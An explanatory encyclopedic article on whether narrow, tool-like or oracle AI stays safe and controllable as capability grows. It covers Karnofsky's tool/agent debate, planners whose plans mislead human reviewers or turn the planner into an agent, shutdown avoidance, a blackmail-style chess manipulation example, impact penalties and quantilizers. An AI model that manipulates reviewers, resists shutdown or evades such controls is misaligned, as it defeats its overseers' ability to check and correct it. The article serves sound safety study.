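# Whether narrow or tool-like AI systems stay safe and controllable as they grow more capable

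## What "narrow", "tool" and "agent" mean

Narrow AI and tool AI are deliberately restricted kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). A narrow system is competent in only one field or task, as a chess program is. A tool gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decisions and actions to them, as a navigation app does when it proposes a route. Both differ from an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to bring about an outcome, and most of all from a general-purpose agent, which can do so across many fields. Since at least 2012, researchers have argued over whether developers could get most of the benefits of very capable AI, and avoid the worst dangers, by building restricted systems instead of general agents. The argument is hard to follow without fixed terms, because people use the same words for different restrictions, and a system with one restriction may lack the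 others.

"Agent" is the loosest of these words. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research literature and found that the term still has no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", so the test is whether the user hands over the whole task. Anthropic's definition requires a language model (a system trained on text to produce more text) to direct its own steps and use of software tools. A fixed script that books a flight and calls a language model once along the way would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

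### Training, goals and alignment

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but they train most modern AI. They take a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers called weights, and choose a numerical score for how well it does some task. An algorithm then adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the score. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of image recognition, where the network outputs a probability for each possible label and each adjustment raises the probability of the correct one. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, and nobody can simply read it off the weights.

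In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for behaviour. The system acts and receives a number that depends on the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the trained system does not necessarily have reward, or the thing its developers rewarded, as its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a video game case in which an agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway.

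Alignment is the match between what a system actually pursues and what its developers and users intend. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but harmlessly. Researchers worry about worse cases because of instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. Examples include acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, since a system can't achieve anything while it is switched off. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would still converge on similar instrumental ones. Together, these two theses make the worry general. Both are about systems that have goals and can act on them, and a restriction is an attempt to build a system they don't apply to.

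### Four restrictions

A narrow system is restricted to a particular field. According to Aguirre, a narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task, while a general-purpose system performs many tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. A narrow system can still be powerful and hard to predict. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it can only play chess. Training on a narrow task can also produce a general system. Developers first train language models to predict text, and the resulting systems are general because predicting text well takes so many different abilities.

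A system is a tool or an oracle if its actions are restricted. An oracle only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle. According to the guide, an oracle may have no goals at all, or it may be a full agent whose only permitted acts are its answers.

A restriction on goal-directedness limits the degree to which a system selects its outputs because of the outcomes they would bring about. A forecasting system might output a 70% chance of rain because the data support that figure, or because that figure would keep people at home. The output is the same in both cases, but only in the first is the system a non-agentic predictor, meaning one that predicts without trying to influence what happens.

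The remaining restriction is on the size of the task. Bostrom's "genie" carries out one high-level command and then waits for another, whereas his "sovereign" acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. People usually picture a task-directed system as a genie. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16*, the guide's next instalment, proposed a stricter version that would solve a given problem using no more than a fixed number of megajoules of energy, then halt. Such a system might have goals and might work in any field, but its safety would depend on the task being small.

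These restrictions can vary independently, at least in theory. The 2014 guide describes an "autonomous tool" that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular science books unsupervised, but does not aim at any particular result in the world. This tool would be restricted in its goals but not in its actions, while an oracle with an agent behind it would be restricted in its actions but not in its goals.

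### Karnofsky's two procedures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the distinction between tool and agent its best-known form in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that wanted to build AI with provably good goals. In the passage that readers reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described two programs that begin with the same step. Each takes a fixed set of data D and calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P:

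A* = the action A with the highest value of P(A), given D.

In the second step, the agent executes A*, while the tool reports the calculation to a person in readable form: what A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps, but he held that the program does not work by maximizing one, so nothing leads it to trick the driver. He thought other software works in much the same way. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, ran in an "agent mode" when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators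 could as easily have had it display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

This definition doesn't restrict a tool to one field or limit its ability. Karnofsky had in mind a tool with general intelligence, which he expected to be extremely useful and far safer than an equally capable agent. His argument assumes that calculation and execution are separable, so programmers can keep the first and replace the second with a display. He thought this was true of nearly all existing software and, with less confidence, of intelligence in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied that a planner of this kind would have many of the same problems as an agent. The assumption fits a route planner better than a neural network. Developers of a language model can withhold the power to act, but they never wrote a step that lists candidate actions and scores them by a known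 P, so they have no such list to display.

### Three properties and three pillars

Two more recent schemes classify AI systems differently. Aguirre names three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the great danger lies in systems with high levels of all three, a combination he considers unique to humans so far. Systems with only one of the properties are the least troublesome. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives as examples an auction-bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program (intelligence). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but, in his view, take serious effort to manage.

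LawZero, the research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*). Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By this test, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no goal if its training only rewards giving high probability to what the data contain, but it has a preference if its developers make errors on one category count double. LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, is meant to combine high intelligence with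 few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

The schemes look alike, but they treat generality and goals differently, which changes how they classify some systems. Aguirre treats generality as a separate property. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier and longer account of LawZero's ideas, treats narrowness as a limit on intelligence, produced by training on a small range of data or by distilling a specialised system out of a general one. Whether a system with superhuman skill in a single field counts as very intelligent therefore depends on whether the intelligence pillar includes breadth. Aguirre also discusses goals but doesn't give them an axis in his diagram. A chatbot that had acquired its own goals, but that people used only under close supervision, would score low on autonomy and look fairly safe there. In LawZero's scheme, the same chatbot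 would already have two of the three pillars.

They also use "tool" differently. Karnofsky means a system that leaves execution to people. Bostrom, as quoted by a participant in the *Superintelligence 16* discussion, means a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", regardless of who carries out its output. Aguirre's definition is much wider. It covers any AI that stays away from the triple intersection and under dependable human control, including what his essay's table of terms calls "competent but narrow and controllable agents". A claim that tool AI is safe may therefore be true under only some of these definitions.

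The 2025 LawZero paper claimed that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers of lost control, so eliminating any one would mitigate most of those dangers. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues made the more cautious claim that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the associated risks. This is easier to defend because every pillar comes in degrees and no useful system has an affordance level of zero, since even displaying an answer affects somebody.

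### Five systems

The definitions are easiest to compare on actual kinds of system.

| System | Field | Action | Goal-directed? | Size of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine, used for analysis | Chess | Displays moves | Yes, about the board | One position |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | Displays a structure | Little or not at all | One protein |
| Self-driving car | Driving | Steers and brakes in traffic | Yes | One trip |
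| Chatbot | Almost any | Writes text to a user | Depends on its training and instructions | One reply |
| Same chatbot in a scaffold | Almost any | Whatever its software tools permit | Yes, if the scaffold supplies a goal | Until the loop stops |

Chess engines have been classed both as tools and as goal-directed systems. Karnofsky lists Rybka, a leading engine of the time, among his tools. Fornasiere and colleagues use a chess engine as their standard example of a goal-directed system, because it prefers winning to losing. Both descriptions are accurate. The engine searches for a win in the first of Karnofsky's steps, then displays what it found. It causes little alarm because its preferences extend only to the board. Much of the tool AI debate is about whether the same kind of search would stay harmless if it ranged over plans for the real world.

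DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, has all these restrictions. It is superhuman at its task, so high ability in one field does not require a general system. By Aguirre's figure, DeepMind built it with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a general language model.

A self-driving car is narrow, but it is also an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades several systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "efficacy", meaning causal impact on an environment. A Waymo robotaxi gets 4 for efficacy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets 2 for efficacy and 3 for generality. These grades are judgements, but the ordering is hard to dispute, because the car can do fewer kinds of task and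 can kill a pedestrian. The car is also less narrow than it seems. Aguirre notes that driving takes extensive knowledge of the world when the required reliability is high enough, and this may be true of other jobs that look narrow.

A chatbot that only writes text is general in the subjects it covers but restricted in the actions it can take. That restriction may be weaker than it sounds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale assigns an efficacy of 4 to a machine that makes substantial and lasting physical changes by itself, and a system that affects the world only through people can reach the same level if its influence is comprehensive.

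Putting the same chatbot in a scaffold removes the restriction on action. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to memory, tools or other models. It can state a goal in the text it sends to the model, carry out the step the model proposes, feed back the result and ask for the next step, all without changing the model's weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the models differ, but they also argue that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. Fornasiere and colleagues agree that a scaffold can give goals to a language model that had none as a predictor. "Tool" and "agent" therefore often describe a whole system, and a safety test of the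 model alone may miss what that system can do.

### Four senses of "stays safe"

People who ask whether a restricted system stays safe as it grows more capable may be asking any of four things.

They may mean that the system is aligned, in the sense that it pursues no unintended goals. A predictor with no goals would meet this standard, even though it has no good goals.

Calling an AI system safe may mean that people can correct or stop it. A misaligned system can still be safe in this sense if it cannot resist, and an aligned one can be unsafe if it works too fast for anyone to intervene. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that even a reliable shutdown button has proved difficult to engineer for an agent that maximises reward, because the agent would lose all its future reward when someone pressed the button. Aguirre wants the kind of guarantee engineers use, which gives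 a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He adds that formal proof can currently provide this only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

Or the concern may be that somebody will use the system to do grave harm. An oracle that works exactly as intended will answer a malicious user as well as a good one, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists the design of biological weapons and tailored political propaganda among the possible misuses of LawZero's own non-agentic system. Growing capability worsens this risk most directly, because a better answer is more useful to a poisoner even if the system has no aims and anyone could unplug it.

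Finally, they may mean that the restriction itself stays in place. Karnofsky's tool and agent share their first step, so a programmer who has the tool can turn it into an agent by changing only what happens to the result. The same LawZero paper describes how a user can also do this from outside, by writing software that repeatedly asks the non-agentic system what an agent would do to reach a certain goal and then carries out the answers.

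## Is a plan safer when a human carries it out?

Karnofsky's tool and agent find their plans in the same way, so the tool is safer only if it helps to have a person read the plan and decide whether to follow it. A year earlier, he had discussed a fuller version of the tool in emails with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). It would work out from the user's request how to score outcomes, use a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each action on a fixed list, and report the action that scored highest.

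Karnofsky's case for safety rests mainly on the report that the program would give its user. The report would break the recommended action into parts and show the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions. A user who disliked a result could add a constraint and run the program again. If more data would help, the program would explain why and propose a way to collect them. It might still misinterpret a request and rank the wrong action first. But Karnofsky argues in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* that it would have no reason to disguise the mistake, so a careful reader would have a fair chance of finding it.

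Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a program would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought it safe only with users who meant well and let other people check them. Tallinn objected that anybody could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sent that data. Karnofsky thought it was neither easy nor tempting to connect Google Maps to a car in this way. Robotaxis have since weakened that example, because they follow computed routes with nobody at the wheel, but his main claim was about what happens when a person reviews the plan.

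### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that "show the user a plan" is an English phrase and not yet a design. He listed four things about the program that nobody had explained: how it would understand what the user wants, how it would predict the effects of actions, how it would find a good plan without examining every possible one, and how it would explain the result. He argued that making this approach safe would take largely the same skills and insights as making a safe agent, though he did not claim that it must fail.

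Even when a human carries out the plan, somebody still has to specify what counts as a good one, and the score does not fully determine which plan comes out. No program can check every action, so a real planner takes short cuts. Yudkowsky gives the example of weighted A*, a standard route-finding method that guarantees only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. Which route it finds depends on details of the algorithm. On harder problems, the gap in difficulty between scoring a solution and finding one is wider. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but by his account it took researchers about 30 years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that solves every position in at most 20. A planner's answer therefore depends on both the score and which plans are easy to reach with its search method. A driver following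 directions loses a few minutes as a result, but when a plan affects a whole society, the search may reach something that the score failed to rule out.

The report also influences its reader, and the designers have to decide whether to count that influence when they score it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate because the answer helped bring it about. Scoring reports by the outcome instead of their accuracy would allow useful falsehoods, and scoring them by the reader's happiness would favour persuading the reader to take drugs.

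Karnofsky could answer that his program does not choose its report for its effects. As a comment on *Objection 2* points out, this depends on whether the prediction step computes what would happen if people carried out the action or what would happen if the program displayed it. The reader's reaction affects the score only in the second case, so a misleading report gains no advantage in the first. A programmer who writes the prediction step by hand can choose the first. Developers who train a planner on people's ratings of its plans have less control, because training reinforces whatever people rate highly, including persuasive mistakes.

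Yudkowsky's other difficulty is that a useful plan may be too complex to check. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Any summary short enough to read leaves out nearly all of it. If the program is told to prefer understandable plans, its score for a plan again depends on the reader's state of mind. He also gave the example of a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer, where people could not verify for themselves how the protein would fold. That example is less worrying than the chess one, because a laboratory can make the protein and test it without following the reasons for its design. People often rely on things they do not understand if they can test them easily and survive a failed test.

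### Plans that put the planner in charge

*Tools want to become agents*, a short essay by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a further reason to distrust the highest-scoring plan. It starts from a planner that looks for the best use of its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The planner is itself one of those resources, and may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the planner becomes more capable. People could easily reject an open proposal to do this, but a complicated plan could do it as a side effect. The plan might copy the planner's software into another system, or arrange for people to consult the planner constantly and always take its advice.

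A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits how long the planner runs but not what the plan contains. The objection works only if stopping is part of the goal itself, so that any plan that leaves an agent running scores badly, and nobody in the exchange explained how to write such a goal. Google Maps avoids the problem more simply, because it can only suggest routes. Armstrong's argument applies to planners that can represent themselves as something to use, such as a language model trained on text about AI, but not to route planners.

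Complexity leads to a similar result. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised dialogue between the blogger Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth, pointed out that no planner can list all its moves before a chess game, because the opponent has too many possible replies. Scientific research is even harder to plan, since a surprising result may change how the researchers understand the problem. A planner in such a setting may find no plan or run out of time. Otherwise, it can propose that another reasoning system make decisions as events unfold, or it can give one step at a time and ask for new observations. The reviewer then approves either a decision-maker or a series of moves whose purpose is hard to see. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a cancer cure found by very fast trial and error.

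### Is the danger in the search?

These arguments suggest that a plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out. Yudkowsky defended a general version of this view in September 2021, in a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They considered a system that plans much better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select those plans, and why it should matter that its output affected the world through people. If a superintelligent system designs a molecular machine and outputs the DNA sequence for building it, the same machine gets built whether the system emails the sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it.

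Yudkowsky also asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind and wants nothing, but if killing the people nearby would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. In Yudkowsky's view, such plans are dangerous because of how the world works, and any strong enough search will find them.

Ngo answered by distinguishing a system that works out what would achieve a goal in a hypothetical situation from one that chooses what to say as a means of achieving its own goal. He argued that only the second is pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky agreed that a planner for purely hypothetical situations was a coherent idea and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would produce exactly this, and he noted that a plan fatal to its readers in a hypothetical world might also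 be fatal to real readers. Anybody could also describe the real world to the planner and call it hypothetical. Today's scaffolds support this last point, though they don't show that the model was pursuing anything before it was placed in one.

The DNA example also understates the part a human could play. Someone who only retypes a sequence adds no safety, but someone who can tell what it does might. Ngo's distinction matters here because honest errors are easier to find than errors presented to win approval. He suggested that training might lead a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of molecular machines that spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal. Yudkowsky is right if 1% is ever enough to complete such a plan, but Ngo hoped it would not be.

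### The chess objection

Wentworth argues, without mentioning agents, that searching for plans can be dangerous. He considers a list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most plans near the top involve instrumental goals such as acquiring power and resources. Most ways of acquiring them would also conflict with human values, because those values take far more information to specify than the goal does. A reviewer has to recognise the bad plans, and may have to read a very large number before reaching a good one.

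The claim about "most" plans assumes that a planner is equally likely to produce any possible plan. A planner trained on human writing starts with the kinds of plans people describe, few of which involve seizing power. This protection weakens as the planner searches further from those examples, which it must do to find plans that people have missed.

Ngo objected in the comments that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same structure each time, but it plainly fails for chess. Chess programs search and evaluate, play far better than any human, and have not harmed anybody. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing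 cancer should be more like that than like playing chess.

Other commenters answered that chess programs are safe because their model of the world contains only board positions, and their designers can state the goal exactly in terms of those positions. Neither limit holds for a general system that knows about the outside world, even if its task is still chess, because it can also search for ways to influence people. One commenter imagined such a system advising the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The question would hint at knowledge of an affair there and lead the grandmaster to lose on purpose, which would make victory more certain than any opening could.

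The answer explains why chess is safe but not where the danger begins. One commenter suggested that a task is risky if it is both difficult and entangled with the real world, and Ngo asked why the threshold shouldn't be half as high or ten times higher. He was interested in the first AI able to do each task. If a very capable agent would misbehave when asked to cure cancer, that is little evidence about whether a much less agentic system could find the cure. Evolution shaped humans for gaining power over their surroundings far more than for abstract thought, so machines might surpass people at science while remaining poor at taking over.

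Yudkowsky thought this underestimates how much different skills have in common. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. Such a driver is possible in principle, but the first good driver that training finds will probably handle both.

### One plan in a million

A small calculation shows why the strength of the search matters to the reviewer. Suppose that one candidate plan in a million would mislead the reviewer into approving something harmful, and that every such plan outscores every honest one. The planner draws N candidates independently and reports the one with the highest score. It then reports a misleading plan whenever it has found at least one, and the probability of this is

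1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the fraction of misleading plans. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a better reviewer, whom only one plan in a billion would fool.

| Plans searched | One in a million misleads | One in a billion misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |

The planner's motives are the same in every row. A reviewer who had seen only the results of small searches would have good reason to trust the planner, but could infer little from those results about larger searches. To keep the risk constant, the fraction of plans that fool the reviewer must fall tenfold each time the search grows tenfold.

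The result depends heavily on the assumption that misleading plans score highest. If a plan's score had nothing to do with whether it misled anyone, the chance that the top plan was misleading would be one in a million, no matter how long the search. The assumption is reasonable when the score includes the reviewer's approval, or when harmful shortcuts make a plan more effective. It is much less reasonable when the score measures something separate and easy to verify, such as whether a proof is valid. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never improves and that the planner always reports the best plan it finds. Designers could instead have the planner pick at random from the better plans, as proposed systems called quantilizers do.

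The risk also depends on what reviewers do after they catch a misleading plan. Suppose a second check independently catches 99% of the misleading plans in the search of 10 million. If the reviewers discard each plan they catch and move on to the next, they approve a misleading one about 9.5% of the time, because the search turns up ten on average. If they stop using the planner as soon as they catch one, the risk is about 1%.

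### Better reviewers, smaller tests and narrower searches

The reviewer could use a second AI system to look for flaws in the plan, and finding a flaw is often easier than designing a plan without one. If training on ordinary plans can produce a planner that copes with extraordinary ones, similar training might produce a critic that does so too. But a critic built from the same model may miss the same flaws, and somebody has to decide whether to trust it. With AI help, the reviewer's ability need not stay fixed as planners improve, but it isn't guaranteed to keep up.

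People can also test many plans in parts. Karnofsky's report would predict intermediate results, so the user could carry out the first stage and stop if the results didn't match the prediction. This works for drugs, software and most engineering. It fails when the harm appears only once the parts are combined, or when one step is irreversible. Ngo suggested limiting the planner to a short, high-level description, leaving less room for hidden details. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a safe program of that kind, which would print an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. He thought the danger depended on how hard the plan was to find, and that a short plan could be as hard to find as a long one.

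However, a system need not search over actions in the whole world, and the two men were closer to agreeing on this point. Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, that a system could become superhuman at formal proof without becoming an agent, because a machine can check proofs and their subject matter does not include people. He thought science was more dangerous because people have to judge the answers, the system has to model the real world, and designing an experiment means looking for actions with particular effects. The danger of analysing data that others had already collected would be somewhere between that of mathematics and that of active science.

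### How much useful work is safe?

Yudkowsky set an unusually high standard for useful work. He expected that within about two years of the first general AI, many groups would be able to build one that could destroy the world. A plan therefore had to be powerful enough to prevent this, and he could think of no such plan that needed only theorems. Someone who wants better medicines or cheaper batteries can accept a much weaker planner, and his argument is weaker against that use.

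The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the conclusion even at Yudkowsky's standard. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a published set of emails and chats, Shah agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, and that this is frightening. But he argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. Human review therefore raises the level of intelligence at which a planner becomes deadly, and Shah thought there was a fair chance that people could get the help they needed from planners below that level. Yudkowsky had commented on Shah's draft that plans powerful enough to save the world would be little safer if humans carried them out, and that an AI whose plans were too weak to have any inhumanly large effect would be no more useful than a rock.

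They disagreed about whether there is a useful range between those two extremes. Shah expected AI reasoning to deepen gradually, which would leave time to use planners that were strong but still checkable, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Shah wished the earlier debate had spent longer on whether a narrow system could do better alignment research than people, since much of his optimism depended on the answer. Yudkowsky held that any system able to do that work would be dangerous because of the work itself. Ngo disagreed, but he also rejected the idea that narrow systems can't destroy the world if humans carry out their plans, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use them for that.

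## Limiting how hard and how far ahead a system optimises

If the danger of a plan depends on how hard a system searched for it, designers could let the system have goals but limit its search. They could give it a small task, stop it from looking for the very best way to do the task, or train it without rewarding long-range plans. These limits are useful only if they hold as the system becomes more capable, and they all reduce performance somewhat.

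### Tasks with an end

Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) listed research problems for a general-purpose AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users and leaves long-term strategy to them. This is what Bostrom calls a genie, with the added condition that the system can complete each task within limited space and time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this condition, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

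Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia that carried Yudkowsky's list, gives several reasons such a system might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-range aims by itself. It can ask its users questions as it works, and it needs only enough power for the task. Its developers must still explain what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients, but that may be simpler than explaining everything people value. Even so, the entry suggests that the problem might only go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

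In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that needing a person for every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would say and consults them only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would have to predict human judgement much more accurately than a cautious system whose plans people check.

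Goals that a system can finish pursuing are surprisingly hard to specify. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomstick fills a cauldron and keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. This goal has a fixed place, a deadline and a maximum score, but a system that maximises its expected score would still keep pouring. The probability that the cauldron is full enough never quite reaches 1, because a camera or a memory chip might be faulty, so another bucket always raises it slightly. A more capable system would find more ways to raise that probability by another fraction of a percent.

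One repair is to have the system accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron and then stop. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates this kind of restraint with a system that paints one car pink when asked to, without straining for a higher car-painting score. The repair removes the reason to keep pouring, but the system could still choose a bad first plan, such as flooding the whole workshop, which also has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. The designers therefore need a separate rule about side effects.

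### A penalty that misfires

The usual approach to side effects, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it, is to define what would happen if the system did nothing and penalise departures from that baseline. The system then maximises

task score − λ × (distance from the do-nothing outcome),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designers hope that "change little" is easier to define than "do no harm", because it doesn't require a list of everything that matters.

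Arbital's *Low impact* considers a system that is told to cure cancer and penalised for departures from a baseline. A successful cure lowers the death rate, which increases the penalty. The system can reduce the penalty by causing enough other deaths to keep the annual total constant. Its designers could exempt the consequences of completing the task, but then a system told to paint cars could use self-replicating paint, and the spread of the paint would be exempt too. To allow the saved lives and forbid the spreading paint, the designers seem to need to judge which consequences are good, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

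A penalty that works on a weak system may also fail on a stronger one. A system with a crude model of the world predicts that most of its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty steers it towards modest plans. A system that understands physics better may calculate that every action disturbs every particle within reach. If the penalty counts affected particles, it is then the same for every action and no longer influences the choice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts a later kind of penalty to language-model agents. Its method adjusts the penalty's strength during use, because too weak a penalty permits unsafe actions and too strong a penalty stops the agent from acting.

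### Sampling from the top instead of taking the maximum

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit with a mathematical guarantee. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes her "quantilizer" as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises expected utility. It starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person doing the job, would take each action. It ranks the actions by a score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 10%, it picks from the best tenth of the actions a person might take.

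The guarantee follows from the definition in a few lines, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. The actions that remain had a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q, and it gives every other action a probability of 0. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) So the probability Q(a) of choosing any action a satisfies

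Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

If a person following the base distribution would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000. The risk reaches that maximum only when all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%.

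| Fraction kept (q) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 100% (pure imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | No protection |

The ceiling doesn't depend on how well the system scores actions. A more capable system may rank actions in ways nobody anticipated, but it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. None of the other limits discussed here has as clear a reason to keep working as systems grow more capable.

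Quantilizing limits performance, because a quantilizer can only choose among actions that the base distribution already contains. Suppose that one base action in 1,000 completes the task and one in a million causes a disaster. With q = 0.1% and a score that ranks the successful actions highest, the quantilizer could succeed nearly every time with at most a 0.1% risk of disaster. But if only one action in a million completes the task, it needs a q of one in a million to be as reliable, and the upper bound on the risk of disaster is then 100%. The method suits tasks that people would sometimes complete by luck. It helps little when success is as rare as disaster, which may be true of the hardest problems people want AI to solve.

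Language-model developers often use a similar method, generating N answers and keeping the best, as the planner did in the one-in-a-million example. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so choosing the best of 100 has the same limit as sampling from the top 1%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that a larger N can raise the score while lowering actual performance, and develops a statistical method for choosing an N that does no worse than the original model.

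### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The guarantee depends on how safe D is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. This is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple, but somebody has to know that the heap is mostly sound. Testing for this is slow. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about three million harmless samples to be 95% confident that the rate of disaster is below one in a million. If D comes from a neural network trained to imitate people, the rate must stay that low even when the network's mistakes are counted.

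The protection can also disappear over a series of decisions. Three choices in a row, each from the top 1%, can make a particular sequence a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as under D. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Designers could sample one complete plan instead, but they would need a distribution of complete plans that they trust.

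A quantilizer might also hand its task to a system that does maximise. MIRI argues that it will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under D. That was a reasonable assumption about human behaviour in 2015, but it is weaker now that people routinely give work to AI agents.

Carey showed that the guarantee also depends on whether the score is too high or too low. If the score can overstate an action's true value but understate it only by a limited amount, no other strategy has a better worst case than quantilizing. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

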